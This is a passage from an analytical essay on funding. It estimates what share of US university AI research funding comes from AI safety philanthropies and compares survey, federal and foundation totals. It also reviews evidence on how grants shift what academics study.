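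Since then, funding for catastrophic risk has grown to twelve times funding for AI ethics in the 2026 figures, though the comparison leaves out many smaller ethics donors. The OpenAI Foundation could also go in the middle column. It gave $50 million to community non-profits through a fund it launched in 2025, and the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 organisations. Including the second round would reduce the ratio to about eight to one, but most of those groups provide local services, arts or journalism, and few would call their work AI ethics.

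Safety donors haven't necessarily taken money away from AI ethics. Humanity AI's pledge suggests that foundations interested in present harms are still willing to spend heavily, and some donors support both causes. Packard, a Humanity AI member, also contributed to the AI Safety Fund. The Omidyar Network and Open Philanthropy have both funded EleutherAI, a non-profit that studies how AI systems make decisions.

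The two kinds of funding are much closer in size at universities. Open Philanthropy's grants to universities total $6 million to $26 million a year, while Humanity AI's might total $11 million if its early pattern continues. HAI spends a similar amount on research, some of it on ethics. Like Coefficient Giving, the ethics donors have moved away from universities. Their $26 million initiative of 2017 was based at two universities, but the first Humanity AI grants went almost entirely to independent organisations.

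## Why the figures do not match

Foundations list what they have promised, universities report what they have spent, and federal agencies estimate how much of their budgets went to AI. Dividing one of these figures by another can give a misleading funding share. Most of these errors are small, but mixing up fields, counting several years of funding as one, or changing the definition of safety can each make the share wrong by a factor of two or more.

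### AI research outside computer science

The National Science Foundation's *Higher Education Research and Development Survey* (HERD) has no separate field for AI. Its fiscal 2025 questionnaire divides research into 40 fields and lists AI only as an example of computer and information sciences. It puts robotics under mechanical engineering, computational biology under biological sciences, and medical informatics under health sciences. Research on AI policy could go under law, political science or "other social sciences", which includes national security studies.

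Universities should split a project between fields where they can. But their departments don't always match the survey's fields, as the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (2025) acknowledges, so two universities could report similar projects under different fields.

Estimated university spending on AI research is $1.4 billion to $2.0 billion within computing and $2.4 billion to $3.1 billion across all fields. If the grants cover every field, comparing them with the computing estimate alone overstates the funding share by 55% to 70%. Treating all $3.96 billion of university computing research as AI understates the share by a factor of two to three.

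The grants also need to be sorted by purpose and country. Only $3.9 million of the $13.0 million in seven university grants from early 2025 was for technical research, so dividing the whole sum by a computing budget would overstate the share more than threefold. Oxford's governance grant accounts for $1.4 million of the roughly $6 million a year in university grants identified for June 2025, and including it in a comparison with American universities makes the share about 30% too high.

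Training grants are a smaller problem, because Berkeley's red-teaming course and the Chicago fellowship together make up only about 5% of the $6 million. The survey excludes training grants unless the trainees work on research projects, so the Berkeley course probably doesn't belong in the comparison.

### Gifts and foundation grants

Universities report gifts for research under "all other sources", so a safety donor's gift to a professor's laboratory may not appear in the non-profit line.

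Many universities have a separate charitable foundation that collects donations for them, and the survey's documents are inconsistent about how to classify this money. Universities filling in the questionnaire are supposed to classify it by its original source, with gifts for research under "all other sources", but the definitions published with the results put it under the university's own funds. The same gift could plausibly be reported in either category.

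This matters when someone uses the non-profit line as a ceiling on what effective altruists could have given. For computing, adding "all other sources" to that line nearly doubles the ceiling, from $110 million to $218 million. Leaving out gifts could also make a safety funder's share of philanthropic money look up to twice as large as it is, though the real error is probably much smaller because much of the money under "all other sources" isn't philanthropy. A funder's share of all university research money doesn't change, because that total includes every line.

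### What the survey misses and counts twice

The survey undercounts what universities spend from their own funds. In fiscal 2024, 6.2% of institutions could not report the start-up, bridge or seed money they gave researchers, and 7.0% could not identify other departmental money for research. These are percentages of institutions, not dollars, but the undercount is probably small. If 7% of universities' own spending on computing research were missing, adding it would raise the total for computing by less than 2%.

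Some errors make the total too large. Federal agencies have adopted a broader definition of research than the survey's, and many universities have followed them. Universities also use these figures to compare themselves with one another, which gives them a reason to include as much as possible. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics doesn't estimate how much these errors add to the total.

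Total university research spending counts some money twice, because universities pass grant money to one another. If Berkeley wins a grant and sends part of it to Cornell, both report that part as research spending. In fiscal 2024, universities reported passing $5.8 billion to other universities and receiving $6.0 billion from them, about 5% of all university research spending. If the proportion is similar in computing, removing the duplicates would make a safety funder's share about 5% larger.

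### Two federal totals for 2024

The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) puts federal AI research for 2024 at $2.98 billion. The next supplement, published in May 2026, puts it at $3.91 billion. The older figure shows what agencies expected to fund under the budget Congress had passed, while the newer one shows their final budgets for the year.

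| Funder | Enacted, 2024 report | Actual, 2026 report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | $211 million | $468 million | +$256 million |
| NSF | $603 million | $825 million | +$222 million |
| NIH | $1,060 million | $1,270 million | +$210 million |
| Department of Defense | $715 million | $806 million | +$91 million |
| ARPA-H, a health research agency | $51 million | $136 million | +$85 million |
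| All others | $338 million | $408 million | +$69 million |
| **Total** | **$2,978 million** | **$3,911 million** | **+$934 million** |

Some rows and columns are a million dollars or so off because of rounding.

A small part of the increase is supplemental money, which Congress provides on top of the ordinary budget. The older report lists $36 million of it separately, while the newer one includes it in the total. The newer report also lists $47.5 million of supplemental AI money for the Food and Drug Administration in 2024. The older report lists the same amount for 2023, so this money seems to have moved from 2023 to 2024.

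Agencies also appear to have relabelled existing research as AI. With supplemental money included in both reports, AI spending rose by $898 million but spending on all computing research rose by only $666 million, so at least $232 million of the AI increase must have come from within the existing computing budget. Agencies may have changed what they funded, but NIH, at least, seems to have changed some labels. Its spending on large-scale data management rose only from $1,311 million to $1,328 million, but the share it counted as AI rose from 30% to 40%. That change alone added $136 million to federal AI spending.

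The council itself says, more generally, that actual spending on high-priority subjects tends to exceed the amounts requested because agencies fund more proposals that fit those priorities. This may explain much of the increase at NSF, whose total for computing research grew by about $250 million, but it explains the NIH figures much less well.

With the same assumptions about how much reaches universities, the older total would put AI research in all university fields at $1.9 billion to $2.4 billion. A safety funder's share would then look more than a quarter larger. The low case for the narrower estimate, AI within university computing, would also fall from $1.4 billion to $1.1 billion, because AI was 29% of federal computing research in the older report, compared with 35% in the newer one.

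The newer figure is better for 2024, but comparing it with figures from earlier reports exaggerates growth. Federal AI research appears to have risen by 22% between 2023 and 2024, and some of that increase is probably relabelling.

NITRD describes the AI totals on its summary web page as "nondefense", but they include Defense Department spending. Anyone who relied on the label and added Defense spending would count about $715 million twice and understate a safety funder's share by about a fifth.

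### Rival counts of the same funder

Totals for giving by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, differ even more. One independent count, based on the public grants database, put its AI safety grants for 2024 at $63.6 million. The funder's own total is $168 million, 2.6 times as much.

The independent count was meant to cover research on reducing risks from advanced AI, whereas the funder's total also covers security and fieldbuilding. Timing probably contributes too, because the independent count used data available in January 2025, when the database is unlikely to have included every grant from late 2024. Without a list of the grants behind the $168 million, there is no way to tell how much of the $104 million difference comes from each cause.

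For 2025 the independent figure is the larger one. Manifund originally put Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million, compared with the funder's own $351 million. By November 2026, Manifund had raised its figure to $409 million by adding up everything in two of the funder's public lists:

- $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund;
- $85.0 million from the GCR Opportunities Fund, whose initials stand for "global catastrophic risks".

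The first fund may include AI policy grants, which Coefficient Giving doesn't mention in its description of the $351 million, and some grants from the second may have little to do with AI. Both differences would make Manifund's total larger, but unpublished grants would make it smaller. The $351 million is about $27 million more than all the published grants from the AI fund, so at least that much must be in other funds or missing from the database.

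Using Manifund's figure instead of the funder's raises the 2025 total by 14% to 17%. Neither figure shows how much went to universities, so adding up individual university grants is a safer way to calculate the funding share.

Forecasts are even less reliable. Manifund first expected Longview Philanthropy to give $350 million in 2026. It calculated this by taking a running total on Longview's website and doubling its growth over the first half of the year. Manifund later cut the forecast to $200 million.

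### Unpublished grants

Some grants appear late in public records, and others may never appear. Manifund found 226 grants for 2025 in Coefficient Giving's two lists in the summer of 2026 and 232 by November. The funder was therefore still adding 2025 grants at least half a year after the year ended. These late additions were worth only about $9 million, so most of the 2025 grants that will ever be public probably already are. The known gap for 2026 is much larger, about $240 million.

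Manifund says it doesn't know the total of Coefficient Giving's non-public safety grants. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to their donors, partly so that the funds can support confidential projects, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a post about one of its funds.

Unpublished grants make the funding share too low, but they probably affect it less than they affect the funders' totals. The large grants known to be missing for 2026 went to independent organisations, and a university would find it harder to keep a large research grant confidential. The published AI grants are now close to Open Philanthropy's own total, which makes it less likely that the database lacked half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, as a commenter suggested. Doubling the identified university grants is therefore a generous allowance for missing ones.

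### Promised money and spent money

When a funder's giving grows quickly, its commitments in a given year are much larger than the spending from its grants that year. If it gave the same amount every year, the two would be about equal, because payments on old grants would make up for the unspent part of new ones.

If all of Coefficient Giving's safety grants since 2024 lasted three years and paid out evenly from the year of approval, spending in 2026 would be a third of the combined commitments from 2024, 2025 and 2026, or about $506 million. The full $1 billion expected for 2026 is about twice that amount. Counting a four-year university grant in full in its first year would overstate that year's spending fourfold, if the grant also paid out evenly.

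Some commitments also change before anyone spends the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published its 2026 recommendations on 30 September and by mid-October had cut the total by about $1.4 million, or 2%. It withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements.

The figures also cover different years, calendar 2025 for the grants and fiscal 2024 for university spending on computing research. For most universities, the midpoint of fiscal 2024 is 18 months before that of calendar 2025. If university spending kept growing by 9.4% a year, this gap makes the ratio of grants to spending about 14% too high.

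### Regranting

When one funder gives through another, both may report the money. Manifund warns that its table contains some of this double counting but says it has little effect on the overall picture. The figures support that. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, well under 1% of the $505 million on the wide list for that year.

The largest possible overlap in 2026 is the $29 million that Dustin Moskovitz supplied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It isn't clear whether Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion includes this money. If it does, the wide total for 2026 would be only about 2% too high.

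Double counting matters more in comparisons of small funders. The $1.75 million was 29% of Manifund's giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so treating the two as independent funders would overstate how many donors support the field.

Regranting can also hide safety money. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to a $20 million NSF programme on the safety of machine learning systems. The survey asks universities for the original source of their money where possible, but they would normally report an NSF award as federal. A list of Open Philanthropy's direct grants to universities would also omit the $5 million. If universities spend it over three years, it adds about $1.7 million a year, more than a quarter of the $6 million identified for 2025.

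### Overhead and computing credits

Research projects share buildings, administration and other services with the rest of the university. Universities call a project's share of the expense indirect costs, or overhead, and negotiate a standard rate for it with the federal government. If a sponsor pays less than the standard rate, the university reports the difference as research spending from its own funds.

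A hypothetical grant shows how this affects the share. A foundation pays $100,000 for a student and computing, plus 10% for overhead, at a university whose standard overhead rate is 55%. The survey records $110,000 from the foundation and $45,000 from the university. A federal agency paying the full rate would spend $155,000 on the same research.

The foundation therefore gets about 40% more research for each dollar than the agency. If all other funders pay full overhead, the foundation's share of the money available for students and equipment is about 40% larger than its share of total spending. The figures for a foundation that pays the full rate need no correction.

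Donated computing credits, which the survey generally misses, have the opposite effect. Counting each $100 million of these credits would raise the estimate for AI within university computing by 5% to 7% and lower a safety funder's share by about the same proportion.

Safety funders' records can also omit donated computing. Open Philanthropy's list would show a grant to the Center for AI Safety, but no entry for the professors in Schmidt Sciences' safety programme who used the Center's computers.

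### Who decides what counts as safety

No official body decides which university research counts as AI safety, so whoever compiles a list must decide. Funders classify grants by their own reasons for giving. Open Philanthropy paid for tests of how well language models automate legal work because it was interested in risks from advanced AI, but a law school might describe the same project as research on legal technology.

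People who compile grants have to make similar choices. Manifund's table uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's full $35 million for 2025, which is about a fifth more than *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts for AI. That smaller figure covers AI in general, so a strict definition of safety could reduce it further.

Government records sort research by topic and have no category for safety. But one of NITRD's examples of core AI research, the "ability to exploit flaws in an AI system's goals", is close to safety research, and NITRD lists it as a cybersecurity problem. Federal agencies therefore probably fund some work that effective altruists would call safety research, under another name.

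These choices matter most when the figure is a share of safety research alone. Suppose universities spend $20 million a year on projects that describe themselves as AI safety, half of it from effective-altruist funders, and another $80 million from other sources on making AI systems reliable and explaining their decisions. The effective-altruist share is 50% if only the self-described safety projects count, and 10% if the other work counts too.

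### Direction and size of the corrections

The corrections in the table below can't simply be multiplied together, because some apply to the same money. For example, Oxford's governance grant is in both the wrong field and the wrong country for a comparison with American computer science, and removing it once fixes both problems. "Too high" means the uncorrected funding share is higher than it should be.

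| Problem | Uncorrected share | Rough size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing grants in all fields with AI in computing alone | Too high | 55% to 70% |
| Treating all computing research as AI | Too low | Two to three times |
| Comparing policy grants with computing budgets | Too high | More than threefold in the early 2025 sample |
| Comparing Oxford's grant with US spending | Too high | About 30% |
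| Leaving gifts out of philanthropic money | Too high as a share of philanthropy, otherwise unchanged | Up to twofold |
| Missing university funds | Too high | Probably under 2% |
| Money passed between universities | Too low | About 5% |
| Using the older federal total for 2024 | Too high | More than a quarter |
| Adding Defense to the "nondefense" total | Too low | About a fifth |
| Choosing between counts of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants | Either way | Up to 2.6 times |
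| Using Manifund's 2025 total for Coefficient Giving | Too high | 14% to 17% |
| Unpublished grants | Too low | Unknown, but probably less than half for universities |
| Counting commitments as one year's spending | Too high | About twofold for 2026, up to fourfold for a single grant |
| Dividing 2025 grants by fiscal 2024 spending | Too high | About 14% |
| Counting regranted money twice | Too high | About 2% of the wide list |
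| Missing safety money given through NSF | Too low | More than a quarter of identified grants |
| Ignoring low overhead payments | Too low | About 40% in the example |
| Leaving out donated computing | Usually too high | 5% to 7% for each $100 million |
| Defining safety research narrowly | Too high as a share of safety research | Fivefold in the example |

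## Safety grants as a share of academic AI funding

Effective-altruist funders paid for roughly 0.7% of AI research within university computing in the United States in fiscal 2023, and about the same share in the latest year with data. Under other plausible assumptions, the share ranges from 0.3% to 2.6%. It is still fairly small when counting only money that wasn't already tied to a project, unless nearly every uncertain assumption is resolved in the critics' favor.

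### The share in fiscal 2023

Fiscal 2023 ran from July 2022 to June 2023 at most universities. It began just after Open Philanthropy's April 2022 alignment round, and critics such as Gebru were publicly making their charge by then.

Universities spent $3.62 billion on computing research that year, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures*. If AI made up 35% to 50% of that, as in the 2024 estimate, they spent $1.27 billion to $1.81 billion on AI. The lower percentage seems to hold for earlier years too. *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, a chapter of NSF's 2023 budget request, lists $344 million for AI out of the directorate's $1,007 million in 2021, or 34%.

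The comparable grants are those for technical research at American universities, which excludes Georgetown's policy centre, CSET. The table below starts from the grants running in June 2022 and adds a five-year, $11 million grant made in 2021 to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Grants without a published term are assumed to last four years in the low case, three in the middle case and two in the high case. The high case also includes MIT's research on AI trends, because MIT may have reported it as computing.

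Some grants are certainly missing, so the middle case adds half as much again for them and the high case doubles the total.

| Fiscal 2023 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 alignment round | $2.9 million | $4.3 million | $7.2 million |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | $2.2 million | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Jacob Steinhardt's 2019 grant | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
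| MIT, AI trends | – | – | $6.6 million |
| Allowance for missing grants | – | $3.5 million | $16.4 million |
| **Safety grants per year** | **$5.5 million** | **$10.4 million** | **$32.8 million** |
| AI within university computing | $1,809 million | $1,537 million | $1,266 million |
| **Funding share** | **0.3%** | **0.7%** | **2.6%** |

The high case assumes the shortest grant terms, the most missing grants and the smallest estimate of AI research, so the true share is probably well below 2.6%. Its allowance of $16.4 million is large enough to cover the FTX Future Fund's university grants, which are hard to trace. If universities received 44% of that fund's $32 million, the same share as in Open Philanthropy's early 2025 grants, and spent it over two years, those grants would add $7 million a year.

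The funders' totals provide a rough check. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* uses public grant databases to estimate that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million for AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4.3 million. If American computer scientists had received all $80 million and spent it within a year, the share would have been 5.2%. They received much less, because these funders also support independent organisations, policy work and people abroad.

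Including policy research changes the share less than CSET's size might suggest, because the comparison would then have to cover AI research in all university fields. CSET's $11 million a year and MIT's grant would bring the low case to about $20 million and the high case to $44 million. Funding for AI research across all fields was probably $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023, judging by the growth in federal AI spending, so the share would be between 0.8% and 2.2%.

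### The latest year

The share is slightly too high because the best recent snapshot of grants is from June 2025, while the latest university figures are for fiscal 2024.

Good Ventures' grants database lists several more university grants that Open Philanthropy made in June 2025. Berkeley received $3.39 million to build a test of how well AI can carry out cyberattacks and about $500,000 to study the behaviour of leading models. Stanford received $1.92 million for more robust benchmarks, and the University of Maryland received $218,000 to study whether language models can hide their reasoning in code. These four grants total $6.0 million, more than the $3.9 million for technical research in the early 2025 sample. Some may come from the $40 million call for proposals.

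The same database page lists $10.9 million that month for OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. This is nearly twice the total of the four university grants.

| Latest year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, Aaronson, Tarsney and Knox | $1.9 million | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | $2.2 million | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Six 2025 grants without a known term | $1.9 million | $2.5 million | $3.7 million |
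| Open Philanthropy money given through NSF | $1.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |
| MIT, AI trends | – | – | $5.1 million |
| April 2022 round, if still running | – | – | $3.6 million |
| Allowance for missing grants | – | $4.2 million | $18.2 million |
| **Safety grants per year** | **$7.7 million** | **$12.5 million** | **$36.4 million** |
| AI within university computing | $1,978 million | $1,681 million | $1,384 million |
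| **Funding share** | **0.4%** | **0.7%** | **2.6%** |

The six grants are the four from June and two smaller ones to Berkeley's InterACT Lab and the University of Illinois. The allowance in the high case would cover the rest of the $40 million call even if American universities won all of it and spent it within two years.

The share in the middle case hardly changed between the two years. The estimates are too rough to show a small rise or fall, but a doubling of grants to American computer scientists would probably have shown up.

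$12.5 million would pay for about 56 ordinary computing grants for a year, at NSF's 2021 average of about $224,000 each. NSF's computing directorate made 1,625 research grants in 2021, lasting 3.1 years on average, so it probably had about 5,000 running at once, in AI and other subjects.

The university total includes a lot of military work that arguably no foundation would try to influence, such as projects at Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory. Removing all $1.15 billion of Defense Department money, including the department's funding for ordinary professors, raises the share in the middle case from 0.7% to 1.0%.

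### An upper bound from official statistics

The HERD Survey gives an upper limit on the share without a list of individual grants, because foundation grants and research gifts should appear under "nonprofit organizations" or "all other sources". In fiscal 2024 these two categories came to $217 million for computing, or 5.5% of the total for university computing research, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Safety grants could not have made up a larger share than that.

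The limit on safety grants' share of academic AI research funding is higher because AI is only part of computing. The table gives this limit for three years, using the Center's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds and R&D field* for fiscal 2022.

| Fiscal year | Non-profits | All other sources | Limit, all computing | Limit if AI is 50% of computing | Limit if AI is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
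| 2022 | $87 million | $59 million | 4.5% | 9% | 13% |
| 2023 | $103 million | $73 million | 4.9% | 10% | 14% |
| 2024 | $110 million | $108 million | 5.5% | 11% | 16% |

The true share must be far below the figures in the last two columns. Safety grants could reach those figures only if Schmidt Sciences and every other foundation gave nothing to computing, and if none of the money in either line came from foreign governments or other universities. If AI made up the same share of these two lines as of computing research in general, the upper limit for AI is also 5.5%.

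The limit rose between 2022 and 2024 mainly because "all other sources" grew by 82%. The non-profit share of computing research stayed at 2.7% to 2.8% throughout. Safety grants could still have grown by replacing other foundations' money, but a large influx of new philanthropy into computer science would probably have raised the non-profit share.

Some safety money escapes the limit. The main exceptions are these:

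- **Policy research.** CSET's money would normally count as social science. In fiscal 2024, non-profits gave $119 million for political science and $203 million for the survey's miscellaneous social sciences, so several million dollars of safety grants would be hard to notice there.
- **Electrical engineering.** Some universities, including Berkeley and MIT, combine this subject with computer science in one department, and a safety project could appear under either. Adding electrical engineering to both sides of the calculation lowers the limit for all research in the two fields to 5.1%.
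- **Money passed through NSF.** Universities report this as federal. The $1.7 million a year that Open Philanthropy probably supplied this way would raise the limit for computing by only 0.04 percentage points.
- **Unrestricted gifts.** These count as a university's own money once it spends them on research. A donor who wants work on a particular risk has little reason to give this way.
- **Universities abroad.** The survey covers only American institutions, so it can't show what safety grants paid for at Oxford or Toronto.

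Growth since 2024 matters more than any of these. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Technical grants to universities made up 13% of the money in the early 2025 sample, and 13% of $1 billion would be about $130 million. Spread over three years, that would add 2.6 percentage points to the share, bringing it to more than 3%. This is probably too high, because the largest new grants have gone to independent organisations, but a few university grants of that size could make the 2025 estimates out of date.

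### Larger and smaller ratios

NSF, the main federal funder of computer science, planned to spend $655 million on AI research in 2026, according to its budget request. A critic could truthfully say that a single foundation, Coefficient Giving, is promising about 50% more than that with its $1 billion.

NITRD estimates that NSF spent $890 million on AI in 2025. Its figure for NSF in the 2026 request was $517 million. Using that figure makes the foundation look almost twice as large, but Congress rejected the request.

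Even the $890 million figure for NSF is less than $1 billion, so the choice of NSF figure matters less than the differences in when and where the two funders' money is spent. Coefficient Giving's commitments will pay for several years of work, mostly at organisations outside universities. NSF's money goes mainly to universities, and a large part of its budget each year pays for grants it has already made.

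Using different totals for the same funders can make safety grants look enormous or trivial.

| Safety money | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's expected 2026 commitments, $1 billion | NSF's 2026 AI request, $655 million | 153% |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 commitments, $351 million | NSF's AI research in 2025, $890 million | 39% |
| Safety grants to US university computing, $12.5 million | NSF's AI research in 2025, $890 million | 1.4% |
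| Safety grants to US university computing, $12.5 million | All federal AI research in 2025, $4.19 billion | 0.3% |

The last row is misleading in the other direction, because much federal AI research takes place outside universities.

### Money not already committed

Critics can still object that most research money is already tied to existing projects, so a donor of new money could have influence out of proportion to its share of all spending.

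NSF's average computing grant lasts 3.1 years, so if other outside funders are similar, about a third of their money each year comes from new awards. Universities' own funds are partly flexible too. The Center's *Higher education R&D expenditures* for fiscal 2022 shows that 68% of those funds, across all fields, paid for research that universities financed themselves. The rest was cost sharing (a university's contribution to a project with an outside sponsor) or overhead that sponsors didn't pay.

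New outside awards and flexible university funds made up about $1.58 billion of the $3.96 billion that universities spent on computing research in fiscal 2024. If 42.5% of that $1.58 billion (the midpoint of the usual range) was for AI, $672 million was available for new choices about what to study.

A stricter estimate counts only fundamental research. NSF says its computing directorate provides 79% of federal funding for fundamental computer science at universities. Dividing NSF's new awards by 0.79 gives about $158 million of new federal money for fundamental AI research.

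Many safety grants are already committed as well. In the middle case, about $6.6 million of the $12.5 million identified came from new grants, made since December 2024.

| AI money within university computing | Size | All safety grants | New safety grants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New outside awards and flexible university funds | $672 million | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| New federal awards for fundamental research, and flexible university funds | $405 million | 3.1% | 1.6% |
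| New federal awards for fundamental research | $158 million | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The last column gives the fairer comparison because it counts only new money on both sides. Safety grants made up about 1% of the money available for new research choices on the broadest measure, and about 4% on the strictest. The strictest measure leaves out companies, other foundations, universities' own funds and applied federal research, although all of these can pay for a change of topic.

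The objection therefore has some merit. Under the high case's assumptions, new safety grants would equal 11% of the strictest pool, and all safety grants would equal 28%. NSF's slowdown could raise these figures. If the pool of new federal awards shrank by 43%, as the number of NSF's new computing grants had by July 2026, the 4.2% would become about 7%. These donors would then be a noticeable but still minor source of money for someone looking for a first grant.

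These are rough estimates. The 3.1 years is an average for one agency in 2021, and the split of universities' own funds covers all subjects, not just computing. Some of those flexible funds also go to laboratories that a department has promised to support for years.

### Missing data

Better records could narrow the range a lot. Some grants and grant terms are unpublished, the HERD Survey doesn't list the non-profits behind its totals, and no public record shows the field under which each university reported a grant.

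Manifund's Trace database combines many of these sources, including the tax returns in which American charities list their grants. But Manifund warns that most of the cause labels are assigned by AI and may be wrong. University research offices have the missing details, because they record the sponsor, term and yearly spending of each award. Records from Berkeley, MIT and Stanford alone would probably resolve much of the uncertainty.

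Only a large amount of unknown grant money would change the result for academic AI research as a whole. In the middle case, safety grants would have to total $84 million a year to reach even 5% of academic AI funding, nearly seven times the current estimate. That is 39% of what non-profits and "all other sources" gave for university computing research in fiscal 2024. Safety grants could have redirected the whole field before 2026 only if each dollar had far more influence than a dollar from other funders.

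## How a grant changes what academics study

A safety grant redirects research only if it leads someone to study a topic they otherwise wouldn't have. In biomedicine, getting an established scientist to make a moderate change of topic appears to cost about $4 million, several times a typical safety grant to a professor. Recruiting students costs much less. Prizes, forums and career advice may cost even less, but nobody seems to have measured how many academics have changed topics because of them.

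### From money to research

A funder influences research before it awards any grants, because the wording of a call for proposals affects who applies. Professors whose work already fits the call can apply with little effort. Others may describe an existing project in the funder's terms, which changes the proposal more than the research.

Grant winners spend much of the money on people. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, including tuition and overhead, the $600,000 average award in Open Philanthropy's April 2022 alignment round would support two students for three years. Those two would probably do most of the new research, and the rest of the laboratory could continue its existing work.

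Computing limits what students can study. Less than a decade ago, academics could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Training a leading model now costs far more than a university lab can afford, so a group without much computing has to work on theory or smaller models. The $2.6 million that Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley received for computing may therefore have changed which experiments the lab could run, but not anyone's research interests.

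Papers usually appear a year or more after the grant. Whether the work then continues depends on finding another funder, and on whether the students get academic jobs and keep studying the topic.

A grant can affect research in three ways. It can pay for work that a professor had already planned, which at most speeds up that work or frees other money. It can move an established researcher to a new topic. It can also bring in new people, such as students who would otherwise have chosen another subject or left academia for a company. Lists of grants and papers rarely show which of these happened.

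A single grant can support both researchers who already work on AI safety and researchers who are new to it. Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, so Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant can't have introduced him to the subject, but most of the money was for students, some of whom may have been new to it. Scott Aaronson, a theorist at the University of Texas, changed topic in mid-career, but he began working on safety at OpenAI in 2022, about three years before Open Philanthropy's $1.65 million grant.

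### The cost of moving a scientist

NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls, which set aside about $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies.

The data covered 453 funding calls from 2006 to 2009, along with the applicants' publications. Myers looked at how much money each call offered, how similar the call was to a scientist's earlier work, and whether the scientist applied. If extra money had drawn in many people from distant subjects, that would have suggested that scientists need little extra funding to change direction.

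Most scientists stayed close to what they knew. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a funding call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, and that the amount of money mattered much less.

In the summary *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Myers estimates that it takes roughly $4 million to get a scientist to take on a project 30% different from their previous work. Changes of that size are common in the data, but $4 million is far more than NIH awards under any of its usual grants. In an earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers wrote that a change of one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

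Myers also checked whether the winners did the research that NIH wanted. Myers's online appendix explains that NIH reviewers judge applications by scientific field, but the applications then compete for money by disease, so two equally good proposals can have different chances if one institute has a tighter budget. Myers compared such applicants and found that winners published more than losers and that their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. If safety grants work the same way, a professor who takes up alignment for a three-year grant may return to earlier topics unless the funding continues.

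### Applying the estimate to safety grants

If it costs $4 million to shift one professor's research by 30%, and the cost rises in proportion to the size of the shift, a $600,000 grant would pay for a shift of about 4.5%, which is too small to count as a new topic. All the safety grants to American university computing come to an estimated $12.5 million a year, or $37.5 million over three years. That would shift about nine professors by 30%, while the Abdallas counted 267 computer science faculty at four universities alone.

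This may be too pessimistic about what money can do in AI. Biomedical scientists often need new equipment and specially trained staff when they change subject, while many machine learning researchers can start with different data and code. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 natural language processing researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). The interviewees described waves every few years in which people rushed to apply a new method to every available task. These shifts did not require $4 million per researcher. But adopting a popular method that will bring quick publications is easier than taking up a topic that reviewers may not value. One interviewee said that researchers who break with the dominant approach get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days".

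The effect of a grant also depends on how close a professor's existing work is to the funded topic. Robustness and interpretability were parts of machine learning before most safety grants, so a professor who already worked on one of them could move into safety research easily, but their research also changed less.

Switching topics also takes effort outside medicine. Gautheron (2023) studied high-energy physicists and found that the effort of learning new material shaped how they changed topics. Physicists with more of one kind of social capital, which Gautheron calls "power", had more stable research agendas. If AI is similar, the prominent professors a safety funder would most like to recruit may be the hardest to persuade to change topics.

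Myers's estimate is for funding "in expectation", which presumably accounts for the risk that an application is rejected. A foundation that approaches a professor directly removes much of that risk, so it might be able to pay less.

The biggest reason for doubt is that Myers studied people who already had a research record, while a new doctoral student has little earlier work to abandon. Even at $150,000 a year, the generous rate of OpenAI's student fellowships, $4 million would support five students through five-year doctorates. If 70% then went into industry, the current share for people with AI doctorates, one or two would stay at universities.

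A funder that wants to build a field probably gains more from one or two new academics than from a 30% change in one professor's work. This is the best support for the critics' argument that modest grants could have had a large effect. However, some of the students would have chosen safety anyway, and finding out how many requires checking what rejected applicants went on to study.

### Military funding as a comparison

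The Defense Department pays for 29% of university computing research and has funded AI since the field's early years, so its record gives some idea of what a very large funder can change.

Senior researchers told Gururaja and colleagues about an era of "patient money", when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, gave grants without requiring specific results. One interviewee credited Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, with a switch to measuring progress every year. Researchers came to depend on benchmark scores to get grants, and eventually to publish. Some interviewees complained that this deprived ideas of support if they did not score well immediately, including neural networks, which stayed out of favour until 2011. Others thought that benchmarks had brought researchers together and advanced the field.

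These are memories, and DARPA was not the only cause. Statistical methods and a shared dataset called the Penn Treebank had led researchers to compete for higher scores in the 1990s. But the episode suggests that a funder can have a lasting effect by changing how a field measures success, because even researchers who never took DARPA's money had to beat the benchmarks to get published. Open Philanthropy has also funded benchmarks, including $1.92 million for Stanford's. If academics adopt one widely, it could influence many researchers the funder never paid. DARPA, however, could reward high scores with further grants on a scale that no safety funder has matched at universities.

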